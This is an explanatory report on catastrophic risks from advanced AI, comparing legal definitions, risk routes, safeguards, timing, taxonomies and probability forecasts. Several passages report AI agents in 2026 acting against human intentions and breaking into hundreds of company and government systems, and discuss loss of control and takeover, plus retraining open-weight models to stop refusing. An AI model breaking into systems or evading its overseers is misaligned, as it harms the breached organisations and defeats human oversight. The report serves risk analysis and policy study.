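# Near-Term, Medium-Term and Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Advanced AI, and How to Address Each

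## What counts as a catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause, or help people to cause, harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic, the breakdown of a country's power or payment systems, or a lasting loss of human influence over how the world runs. The concern centres on general-purpose AI models, which are computer programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of data and can then write text and software, answer scientific questions or operate other programs. Much of the danger comes from the abilities that make these models useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that writes working code can also help to create malware. A model can therefore contribute to a disaster without malfunctioning, and some of the worst cases would require it to work very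 well.

### Catastrophe in numbers

The word "catastrophic" covers very different amounts of harm, depending on who uses it. A low line comes from American state law. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, applies to developers of frontier models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under the statute, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

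- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's definition uses the same figures as California's, fifty people and one billion dollars. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) quotes the definition and describes how late amendments brought New York's law closer to California's. Legislators chose the fifty-person threshold and could easily have chosen another. One California Assembly committee analysis has 100 people, and a later analysis, apparently of the same bill, has 50. Researchers have begun to use the threshold too. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a Harvard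 study of AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette in October 2026 that his group took its threshold from such laws (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*).

Read literally, the Californian wording excludes a cyberattack in which a person uses a model as a tool under close supervision, unless the model also evades its user's control. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. The statute also identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, more than 10^26 operations, including later modifications. A developer can check that figure without testing what the model can do, but it leaves out the computing a model does while it answers, and some recent gains come from letting models compute for longer at that stage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study from the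 World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, instead defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed number. That tracks the danger better but leaves more room for argument about who is covered.

The religious cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway gives a sense of the scale, though it took place before such models existed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The number of injuries is more than 100 times California's threshold, though the deaths alone would not meet it.

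Other definitions start much higher. OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities in its models, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a scale whose top level began at a million deaths. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, has several million deaths in mind.

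| Source | Term | People | Money or other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in AGORA | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy |
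| Chin | Catastrophic risk | Several million dead | Severe disruption of the global social and political order |

From California's threshold to the expert survey's, the number of people grows by a factor of 20,000, but the sum of money grows by a factor of 100. OpenAI's threshold for money is higher than the survey's, although its threshold for deaths is hundreds of times lower. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore be catastrophic in the survey but fall short of "severe" at OpenAI. An incident with 60 casualties could count as catastrophic in California, but would be two levels below the top of the survey's scale. Saeri and colleagues concede that the criteria may not be equivalent even within one level. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A probability of "catastrophe" is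 hard to interpret without knowing which threshold it refers to.

Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. Chin treats it as the subset of catastrophic risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The two differ in permanence more than in death toll. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would meet every threshold in the table, but humanity would very probably recover from it. A permanent tyranny might be existential even if it killed far fewer people.

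### Three routes to harm

Misuse is deliberate harm by people who use an AI system as a tool. For example, a small group that wants to start an epidemic but lacks the laboratory skill might turn to a model for the missing expertise. The added danger depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available help. A model that repeats a textbook gives next to no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. California's definition similarly excludes information that people can find in much the same form outside such models. Uplift also varies with the user, because a trained biologist and a beginner need different help. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

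Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Concern about it has grown with the spread of agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. According to the Harvard Gazette, agents built by Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI went rogue during 2026 and broke into hundreds of systems belonging to firms and public bodies in Australia and the United States. These agents acted against human intentions, but the breaches do not show that people were unable to stop them, and OpenAI could still announce a pause in training its most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control with no clear path to recovery. Their evidence ends in 2025, however, so their judgement needs to be reassessed given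 the later breaches.

Slow structural change can lead to catastrophe without an attacker or a breakdown. For example, banks, ministries and courts might each hand a few more decisions to AI systems every year because the systems are quicker and cheaper. Each step would look reasonable, but after fifteen years no one may have the staff or knowledge to take the decisions back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, and Chin separates gradual from sudden loss of control for much the same reason. Power can also gradually concentrate in a few people or companies that own the best systems. Neither process has to produce the "single incident" that the Californian definition requires, so a legal threshold of this kind can miss both.

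Hendrycks and colleagues divide the field differently, listing competitive races and organisational failings as separate sources of risk alongside malicious use and rogue AI. It seems more useful to treat races and failings as conditions that make every route more likely. A company in a hurry, for example, may release a badly protected model and also test its agents less. The routes can also overlap. Misuse leads to loss of control when someone deliberately releases a destructive agent and then cannot call it back.

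### Safeguards and open weights

A safeguard is any measure that makes a harmful use or action of a model less likely or less damaging. In the Harvard Gazette, Casper lists safeguards that apply from training to deployment. Developers can leave hazardous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for users whose questions form a worrying pattern. Each measure sometimes fails, so developers combine several, which engineers call defence in depth. Casper thinks the full set, done well, makes a model very secure, but not perfectly secure, against consistent misuse. Bengio and colleagues are more reserved and stress that users still sometimes get harmful answers. Both views can be right, since perhaps few developers apply the full set well.

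All of this works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers and controls every point of access. But anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model answers a request) are public. Open weights benefit researchers and smaller firms, particularly those with few resources, but the developer can't recall the model, and other people can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Casper estimates that such changes cost a few thousand dollars at most, and that open models trail closed ones by about six months. If that gap holds, a filter on a closed model keeps a dangerous ability from the public for about half a year, after which an open model with the same ability and no filter may be available to anyone.

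Many safeguards lie outside the model. Vaccines, well-maintained software and hospitals with spare capacity limit the damage from an attack whichever model the attacker used, and they also help when no model was involved.

### Why timing matters

Protections differ greatly in lead time, the time from starting work on a protection to having it in effect. A developer can add a filter to a model in weeks, but vaccines, treaties, and data centres secure enough to keep out a hostile state usually take years. The latest safe time to start is the date the risk arrives minus the lead time.

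Suppose forecasters expect a risk to arrive in January 2030. The lead times below are round figures to keep the arithmetic simple, and real ones vary a good deal.

| Protection | Lead time | Latest start for January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a closed model | 2 months | November 2029 |
| Secure data centre | 3 years | January 2027 |
| Treaty | 5 years | January 2025 |

Going by this table, in late 2026 the filter can wait three years, the data centre needs a decision within months, and it is already late to start on the treaty. A late treaty could still be useful. If talks began in January 2027, it would take effect in January 2032, and other protections would have to cover the two years before then.

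If the arrival comes one year earlier, there is still plenty of time for the filter, but the last safe date for the data centre has already passed. Policymakers therefore have to decide on slow protections while the evidence is still thin. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma is worst for treaties and large buildings, which need the earliest start and are also the hardest to undo, whereas a bad filter can be replaced in a few weeks.

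Some harms also leave very little time to respond once they begin. Within 100 days after scientists detected and sequenced COVID-19's omicron variant, half of Europe's people and a quarter of Americans had caught it, according to figures that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. A vaccine programme started from nothing on the day of an outbreak would miss most of a wave that fast. Safeguards inside an open-weight model need to be ready even earlier, by the day of release, because the developer can't control the copies after that, even if the first serious misuse comes years later.

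The terms near-term, medium-term and long-term refer to when a risk could arrive. A near-term risk is a catastrophe that existing AI systems could cause or help to cause. A medium-term risk requires abilities that experts expect within about three years. A long-term risk either requires systems well beyond today's, which some experts now expect soon, or builds up over many years. These labels don't determine which risk to address first. If the only protection against a long-term risk takes a decade to build, that risk can require a decision before a near-term one that a developer can fix in two weeks.

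### Who makes the decisions

Developers can act fastest. They choose what to train, whether to release the weights, which safeguards to add and when to stop. Governments set legal duties, pay for public protections and negotiate with other states. The people who defend computer networks and public health usually have no say over the models, but they must repair vulnerable software, watch for outbreaks and keep services running during an attack.

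The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities the most responsibility for dealing with the risks, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Companies therefore have less incentive to spend money on safeguards, because they bear only part of the harm if those safeguards fail. Governments could correct for this, but many are poorly equipped to do it. The World Internet Conference reviewed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems go into use, or for reporting incidents and near misses. Without reports of near misses, a ministry has little evidence for deciding whether to fund protections that must be started years before they are needed.

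## Ways of sorting AI risks by when they arrive

A ministry that has to fund protections years ahead must first put the risks in order. People who work on AI have sorted them by date, by the ability a model would need, by the sequence in which they expect problems, and by the form the harm would take. The same risk can be placed very differently under each method, so the choice of method depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

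### By calendar

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave a US Senate subcommittee a calendar with three periods. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. His periods were:

- **Short-term:** risks from systems that already existed or soon would, such as bias, misinformation, factual errors, and threats to privacy and copyright.
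- **Medium-term:** risks two to three years away, when models much better at science and engineering might help people to cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology, and might shift the balance of power between nations.
- **Long-term:** risks from systems that act on their own and that people struggle to control, with a threat to humanity as a whole at the extreme. He gave no dates for these.

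Employment, he added, fits no single period.

Amodei extrapolated his dates from growth in the power of AI systems, which he measured roughly as the number of chips used in training, times their speed, times the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed doubled every one to two years, and efficiency doubled every year. Together, these rates imply that power grows 5.7- to 20-fold a year. Over his medium term, it would grow between 32-fold (two years at the slow rate) and 8,000-fold (three years at the fast one). That range is wide, and the measure doesn't show which abilities a given increase will bring.

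For biology, Amodei also cited a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. They found that 2023 models could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed for an attack, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models two to three years later would supply all of it if developers added no safeguards.

A legislature needs dates like these to plan a budget, and anyone working out when to start preparing needs an arrival date from which to subtract the lead time. Amodei wanted the senators to write policy for the technology of 2025 or 2026, since a law aimed at the models of 2023 would soon be out of date. In his spoken remarks, he singled out the medium-term risks for their "imminence and severity" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

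A risk that arrives soon is not necessarily mild. Everything on Amodei's short-term list falls well short of a catastrophe, but Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, which sorts eight weapons technologies by period, puts biological weapons and cyberattacks in the near term. Autonomous drones and automated military command come next, and orbital weapons and nanoweapons come last. A biological attack is therefore near-term for Martin but medium-term for Amodei, though they probably disagree less than a reader would think from the labels alone.

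### Marking the 2023 calendar

Amodei's forecast of two to three years covered July 2025 to July 2026, so people can now check it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* took stock of the risks in June 2026, near the end of that window. Amodei is not a neutral judge of his own forecast, and his company was using the essay to promote legislation. Both gave him reason to claim that the biological risk had arrived on schedule, but he did not.

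| Risk in the 2023 testimony | Period he gave | Mark for July 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, misinformation, privacy, copyright | Short-term | Nothing to mark, since he described them as present or imminent in 2023 |
| Cyberattacks | Medium-term | The ability arrived; he called the danger "very real" in June 2026 |
| Biological attacks | Medium-term | Not clearly arrived; he wrote in June 2026 that they "may soon follow" |
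| Chemical and nuclear misuse | Medium-term | No mark; his 2026 essay has no finding on either |
| Shift in power between nations | Medium-term | Partial; he called models strategically important but pointed to no actual shift |
| Loss of control | Long-term, undated | Early signs, sooner than the label suggests |
| Job losses | No single period | Nothing to mark |

The mark for cyberattacks refers to an ability, not to a disaster that has happened. Amodei based it on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that by his account upset the whole field of computer security, and he wrote of potential disruption to finance and infrastructure. His 2023 forecast ("could be misused on a grand scale") could refer to either the ability or an actual disaster, and whether it came true depends on which he meant.

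Amodei's biology forecast is harder to grade because it was about what models would do without safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers then added them. The absence of an attack therefore doesn't show that he was wrong. A fair test would need models with their safeguards switched off.

The early signs of loss of control are the 2026 break-ins by AI agents that the Harvard Gazette described, although some may have happened after July. None amounts to the threat to humanity that Amodei described as a long-term risk. Still, a senator who put off the whole subject in 2023 would have had to return to it within three years.

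By this assessment, Amodei was about right on the timing of cyberattacks, which he mentioned only briefly, and probably too early on biology, which took up most of his technical evidence. That is a respectable result for a three-year forecast, but it would have misdirected anyone who spent their whole budget on biology.

### By capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it must have stronger protections. These safeguards are required once a model reaches that level, whatever the date. If progress is half as fast as forecasters expected, the safeguards are required later, whereas a rule with a fixed date would require them too early.

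This suits a company deciding whether to release a finished model, and with which safeguards. According to Chin, the safety frameworks of frontier developers generally include tests of particular abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas where developers agree they should assess threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour.

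A threshold gives little warning, though. Developers learn that a model has crossed it only when they test the model, and by then it may be too late to start a protection that takes three years to put in place. The tests may also be unreliable. Thresholds also cover only the model's abilities, while much of the danger depends on where the model is used or whom it is used against. A model that can find software flaws is a bigger threat to a hospital that hasn't updated its computers for five years than to a well-defended bank.

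Some risks may never trigger a threshold. Developers usually test for only three of the six kinds of catastrophic risk that Chin examined: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. The other three, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict, are not tied to any obvious ability that a tester could look for in a single model.

Anthropic's experience points to another weakness. Amodei writes that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, unimportant ones can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest dangers turn out to be missing from the list. He says Anthropic has run into this several times with its voluntary policy. The company can revise that policy, but legislators would find a statute much harder to correct.

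His proposal for American law combines a threshold for computing power with one for risk. A qualified outside tester would examine any model above the computing threshold for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks, but not one that merely exceeded the computing threshold.

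### By expected order

In the same essay, Amodei puts the risks in order but gives almost no dates. He writes that cyber risks have arrived, biological risks may soon follow, and serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". If every development came two years later than expected, all the predicted dates would be wrong, but the order would stay the same.

The order is most useful for deciding who should be on alert next. A government that has just set up a team for AI-assisted cyberattacks could use it to argue that the biosecurity team shouldn't wait for a similar shock. But coming first in the order doesn't mean cyber should get the most money. Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe could be far worse. Biosecurity may therefore well deserve more effort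 than cyber.

The risks on Amodei's list can also arrive together, rather than one at a time as in a queue. The agents that broke into computer systems in 2026 posed both a cyber risk and an autonomy risk, the first and third items on his list, in the same incidents. The time between risks could shrink further if AI systems take over much of AI research, which is why he wants outsiders to test for that ability too.

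The order of the risks may also change. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei named cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology" as areas of concern, without ranking their arrival. Many listeners would have assumed biology would come first. Three years later he put cyber first, based on a model built after his testimony.

### By form of harm

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead sorts the risks by how the harm unfolds, separating decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that would kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, typically caused by a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

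Her example of the second kind takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and fake media have left people unsure what to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own emergencies fail to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The years of decline matter more in this story than the attack, because a healthier society might have recovered from the same blackout.

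The distinction helps in deciding what kind of institution to build. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI development modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. A single agency monitoring the largest AI laboratories would probably miss the slow decline she describes, because no single model causes it.

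Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. That explains why a collapse might spread quickly, but not why it would be permanent, and the world did recover from COVID-19. The second objection is that nobody can track so many interacting effects. She argues that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, which seems right. But she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie or which early signals would show that one was near, so regulators would not yet have a specific figure to monitor.

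Chin divides the risks more finely, along seven dimensions, and uses them to match risks with protections:

| Dimension | What it separates | Chin's entry for CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate misuse or accident | Intentional |
| Competency | The model succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Competent |
| Entity | Humans, AI systems or both together | Humans |
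| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting | Single agent |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Linear |
| Reach | Harm mostly to those involved, or to outsiders | Internalised |
| Order | Direct effects, or consequences of those effects | First-order |

CBRN misuse is intentional, for instance, so it makes sense to check customers' identities, whereas an accident calls for clear accountability and a study of what failed. Some entries are debatable. Chin defines internalised harm as harm that falls mainly on people directly involved in the activity, which is an odd way to describe the harm from a contagious disease that could infect millions of strangers.

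None of the seven dimensions is a date, and the time axis in Kasirzadeh's comparison is purely illustrative. The form of a harm, including whether it is sudden or slow, is therefore no guide to when work on it should start. A slow harm can begin with the systems people already use, long before anyone would call it a catastrophe.

### Two camps, and what they disagree about

The words "near-term" and "long-term" are also associated with a dispute within the field. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described a split between "presentists", who wanted attention on existing and near-term AI, including issues like privacy and biased algorithms, and "futurists", who wanted it on radical systems that might come later, such as superhuman AI.

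Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the split a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They gave each side a practical reason to read the other's work, even if the two still disagree about which problem is worse. Futurists should care about the policies, research directions and collaborations set up for today's problems because these could strongly affect what happens later. Presentists could use the futurists' long-range forecasts and contingency plans.

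In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) questioned the terms "near-term" and "long-term", finding that writers used them to conflate four things: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree. For example, a biased algorithm already in use could entrench inequality for generations. The system is current but its effect is long-term, so researchers who sort risks into only two categories may overlook it.

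This kind of confusion has sidetracked real arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already, which a survey about dates could not settle.

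Amodei's three periods can overlap because he defined each one differently. He defined the short term mainly by which systems exist, the medium term by a number of years, and the long term by how independently a system acts. When agents began to act independently within three years, they fit both the medium and the long term.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The angriest arguments are about which risks deserve attention. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Henrik Skaug Sætra lists Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker among the many experts who attacked that year's public statements on extreme AI risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a milder version of this view from the UK House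 of Lords, which considered fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but would not rule out catastrophe. The Lords also listed cyberattacks among near-term security risks, which shows that the division between the two camps fits the dangers of 2026 poorly.

The critics' charge is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least part of it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

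Each study had four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short lead texts, one group about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

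If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should worry less about immediate harms. The estimated effects on that worry were:

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Could AI cause them? | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Could AI cause them? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
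| How likely are they? | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large is the impact? | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How large is the impact? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and the adjustment allows for the number of tests. Six of the seven estimates point away from distraction, although only the first is clearly distinguishable from chance. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, with a P value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third study found a small change in the opposite direction, which makes this drop less worrying than it would be on its own.

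The headlines about existential risk did raise participants' belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which readers can only worry so much, so worrying about doomsday leaves less worry for other harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* states the broader lesson in its title, and it seems fair for public opinion, at least after people read five headlines. But months of news coverage might have a different effect, and the critics also care about money and political attention, which are limited. An official who spends a day on a treaty about superintelligence can't spend the same day on biased welfare software, however worried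 the public is about both. Hoes and Gilardi did not study budgets or parliamentary time, so that part of the charge remains open.

Warnings of extinction may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people are reluctant to think about death and partly because they see no link with their own lives. They find that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who want protection against the most distant risks might therefore do better to start by talking about near-term harms.

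### Near, medium and long term from here on

The definitions in the rest of this report draw on each method, starting with what AI systems can do. A risk is near-term if existing systems are enough to create it, medium-term if it requires abilities that experts expect within about three years, and long-term if it requires systems well beyond today's or if the harm builds up over many years.

"Today" means October 2026. A risk changes groups when a new model or a better test changes the evidence. Bias and misinformation, which Amodei listed as short-term risks, count only if they could contribute to a catastrophe, as they do in Kasirzadeh's scenario. A large AI-assisted cyberattack is near-term. Biological misuse is medium-term on Amodei's account, but some of it may already be near-term, because several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices. Irreversible loss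 of control is medium-term or long-term, depending on whose forecast one accepts. A gradual loss of human influence is long-term, even if existing systems have already begun it, because it would take many years to become a catastrophe.

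## Estimating how likely a catastrophe is, and when

Classing loss of control as medium-term or long-term relies on a forecast, and published forecasts differ greatly. In September 2026, one prominent researcher put the chance of an irreversible loss of control within a year at 4 per cent. In the same month, a forecast produced using a group of AI models put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within a year at 0.01 per cent. The difference between these events explains only part of the gap.

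Forecasters can count past cases, model the steps that lead to harm, pool a panel's answers, or rely on personal judgement. Counting needs the most evidence and judgement the least, so forecasters usually estimate the worst outcomes with the methods that rest on the least evidence.

### Counting past cases

Estimating risk by counting past events works especially well in car insurance. An insurer looks up past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) suggests that using different past data might change the estimate by 20 per cent, and that the estimate would still be accurate enough to set a premium.

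Some AI-related harms leave a similar record. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). At that rate of growth, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median expert on the institute's forecasting panel expected less, $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, but the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in an earlier tournament failed to outperform an algorithm that just extended the current trend. The FBI figure covers all reported cyber-enabled crime, so it can't isolate AI's contribution.

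No AI takeover has happened, but such a short record is weak evidence about the risk. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so general-purpose models have been widely used for about four years. If the risk of a takeover had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of four years without one would have been 96 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it would still have been 66 per cent. The record therefore does little to distinguish between these two risks, and it comes from weaker systems than the ones that worry forecasters most.

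Researchers can sometimes use small events to estimate how likely large ones are. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe, because the process is purely physical. Nobody has a comparable rule for estimating the chance of an AI takeover from the 2026 break-ins by AI agents.

### Modelling the steps to harm

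Without past cases, a forecaster can break the event into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these estimates. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The resulting estimate was about 1.6 per cent.

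Bates also argued that averages mislead when the uncertainty in the steps spans several orders of magnitude, and that the true risk was more likely than not below 3 per cent. If two estimates of a risk are 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent, their ordinary mean is 5.05 per cent, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is only 1 per cent. In the discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk*, one commenter thought the essay far too confident in its choice of average, and a reply, apparently from Bates, conceded that there was a reasonable case for ordinary means too. The ordinary mean seems right for someone making a decision. A minister who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent faces an overall risk of 5.05 per cent.

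The bigger difficulty is that the steps involve systems that don't exist yet. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain's. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, even a correct estimate would leave open whether people could control the resulting AI. Researchers also can't use a model to estimate the chance that the model leaves out an important step.

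### Panels, from 2022 to 2026

A panel pools many people's answers to the same question. Saeri and colleagues ran one in late 2025 as a Delphi study, in which participants read each other's anonymous reasons and could revise their ratings over several rounds. The experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030, assuming organisations and governments add no further AI-specific protections.

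The panel gave each of its 24 risks a more than 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical protections in place. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be above 70 per cent. The risks overlap, so the combined figure would be lower, but the calculation shows how high the panel's estimates are if taken literally. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

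The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the best-known earlier attempt. Some of its 169 participants were experts in particular risks, and others were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, as the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The figures for all causes come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI alone from Narayanan and Kapoor.

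| Event by 2100, as forecast in 2022 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure is about twice the superforecasters' in the first row and eight times theirs in the last. Participants argued for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

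Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have since been resolved. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found much the same over the following period. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

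The institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The experts' better record on AI progress is a reason to take them more seriously on when powerful systems will arrive, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right about whether those systems will kill people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel of AI experts answered a new set of questions in May and June 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the panel's forecasts with those four AI models made in September. All the figures below are for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills about a tenth or more of the world's population.

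| Forecaster and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, median | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

"Rapid" progress means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute says the risk is roughly five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That is right for the risk by 2050 and by 2100, but the risk by 2030 is more than 12 times as high. A good part of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore about how fast AI will progress.

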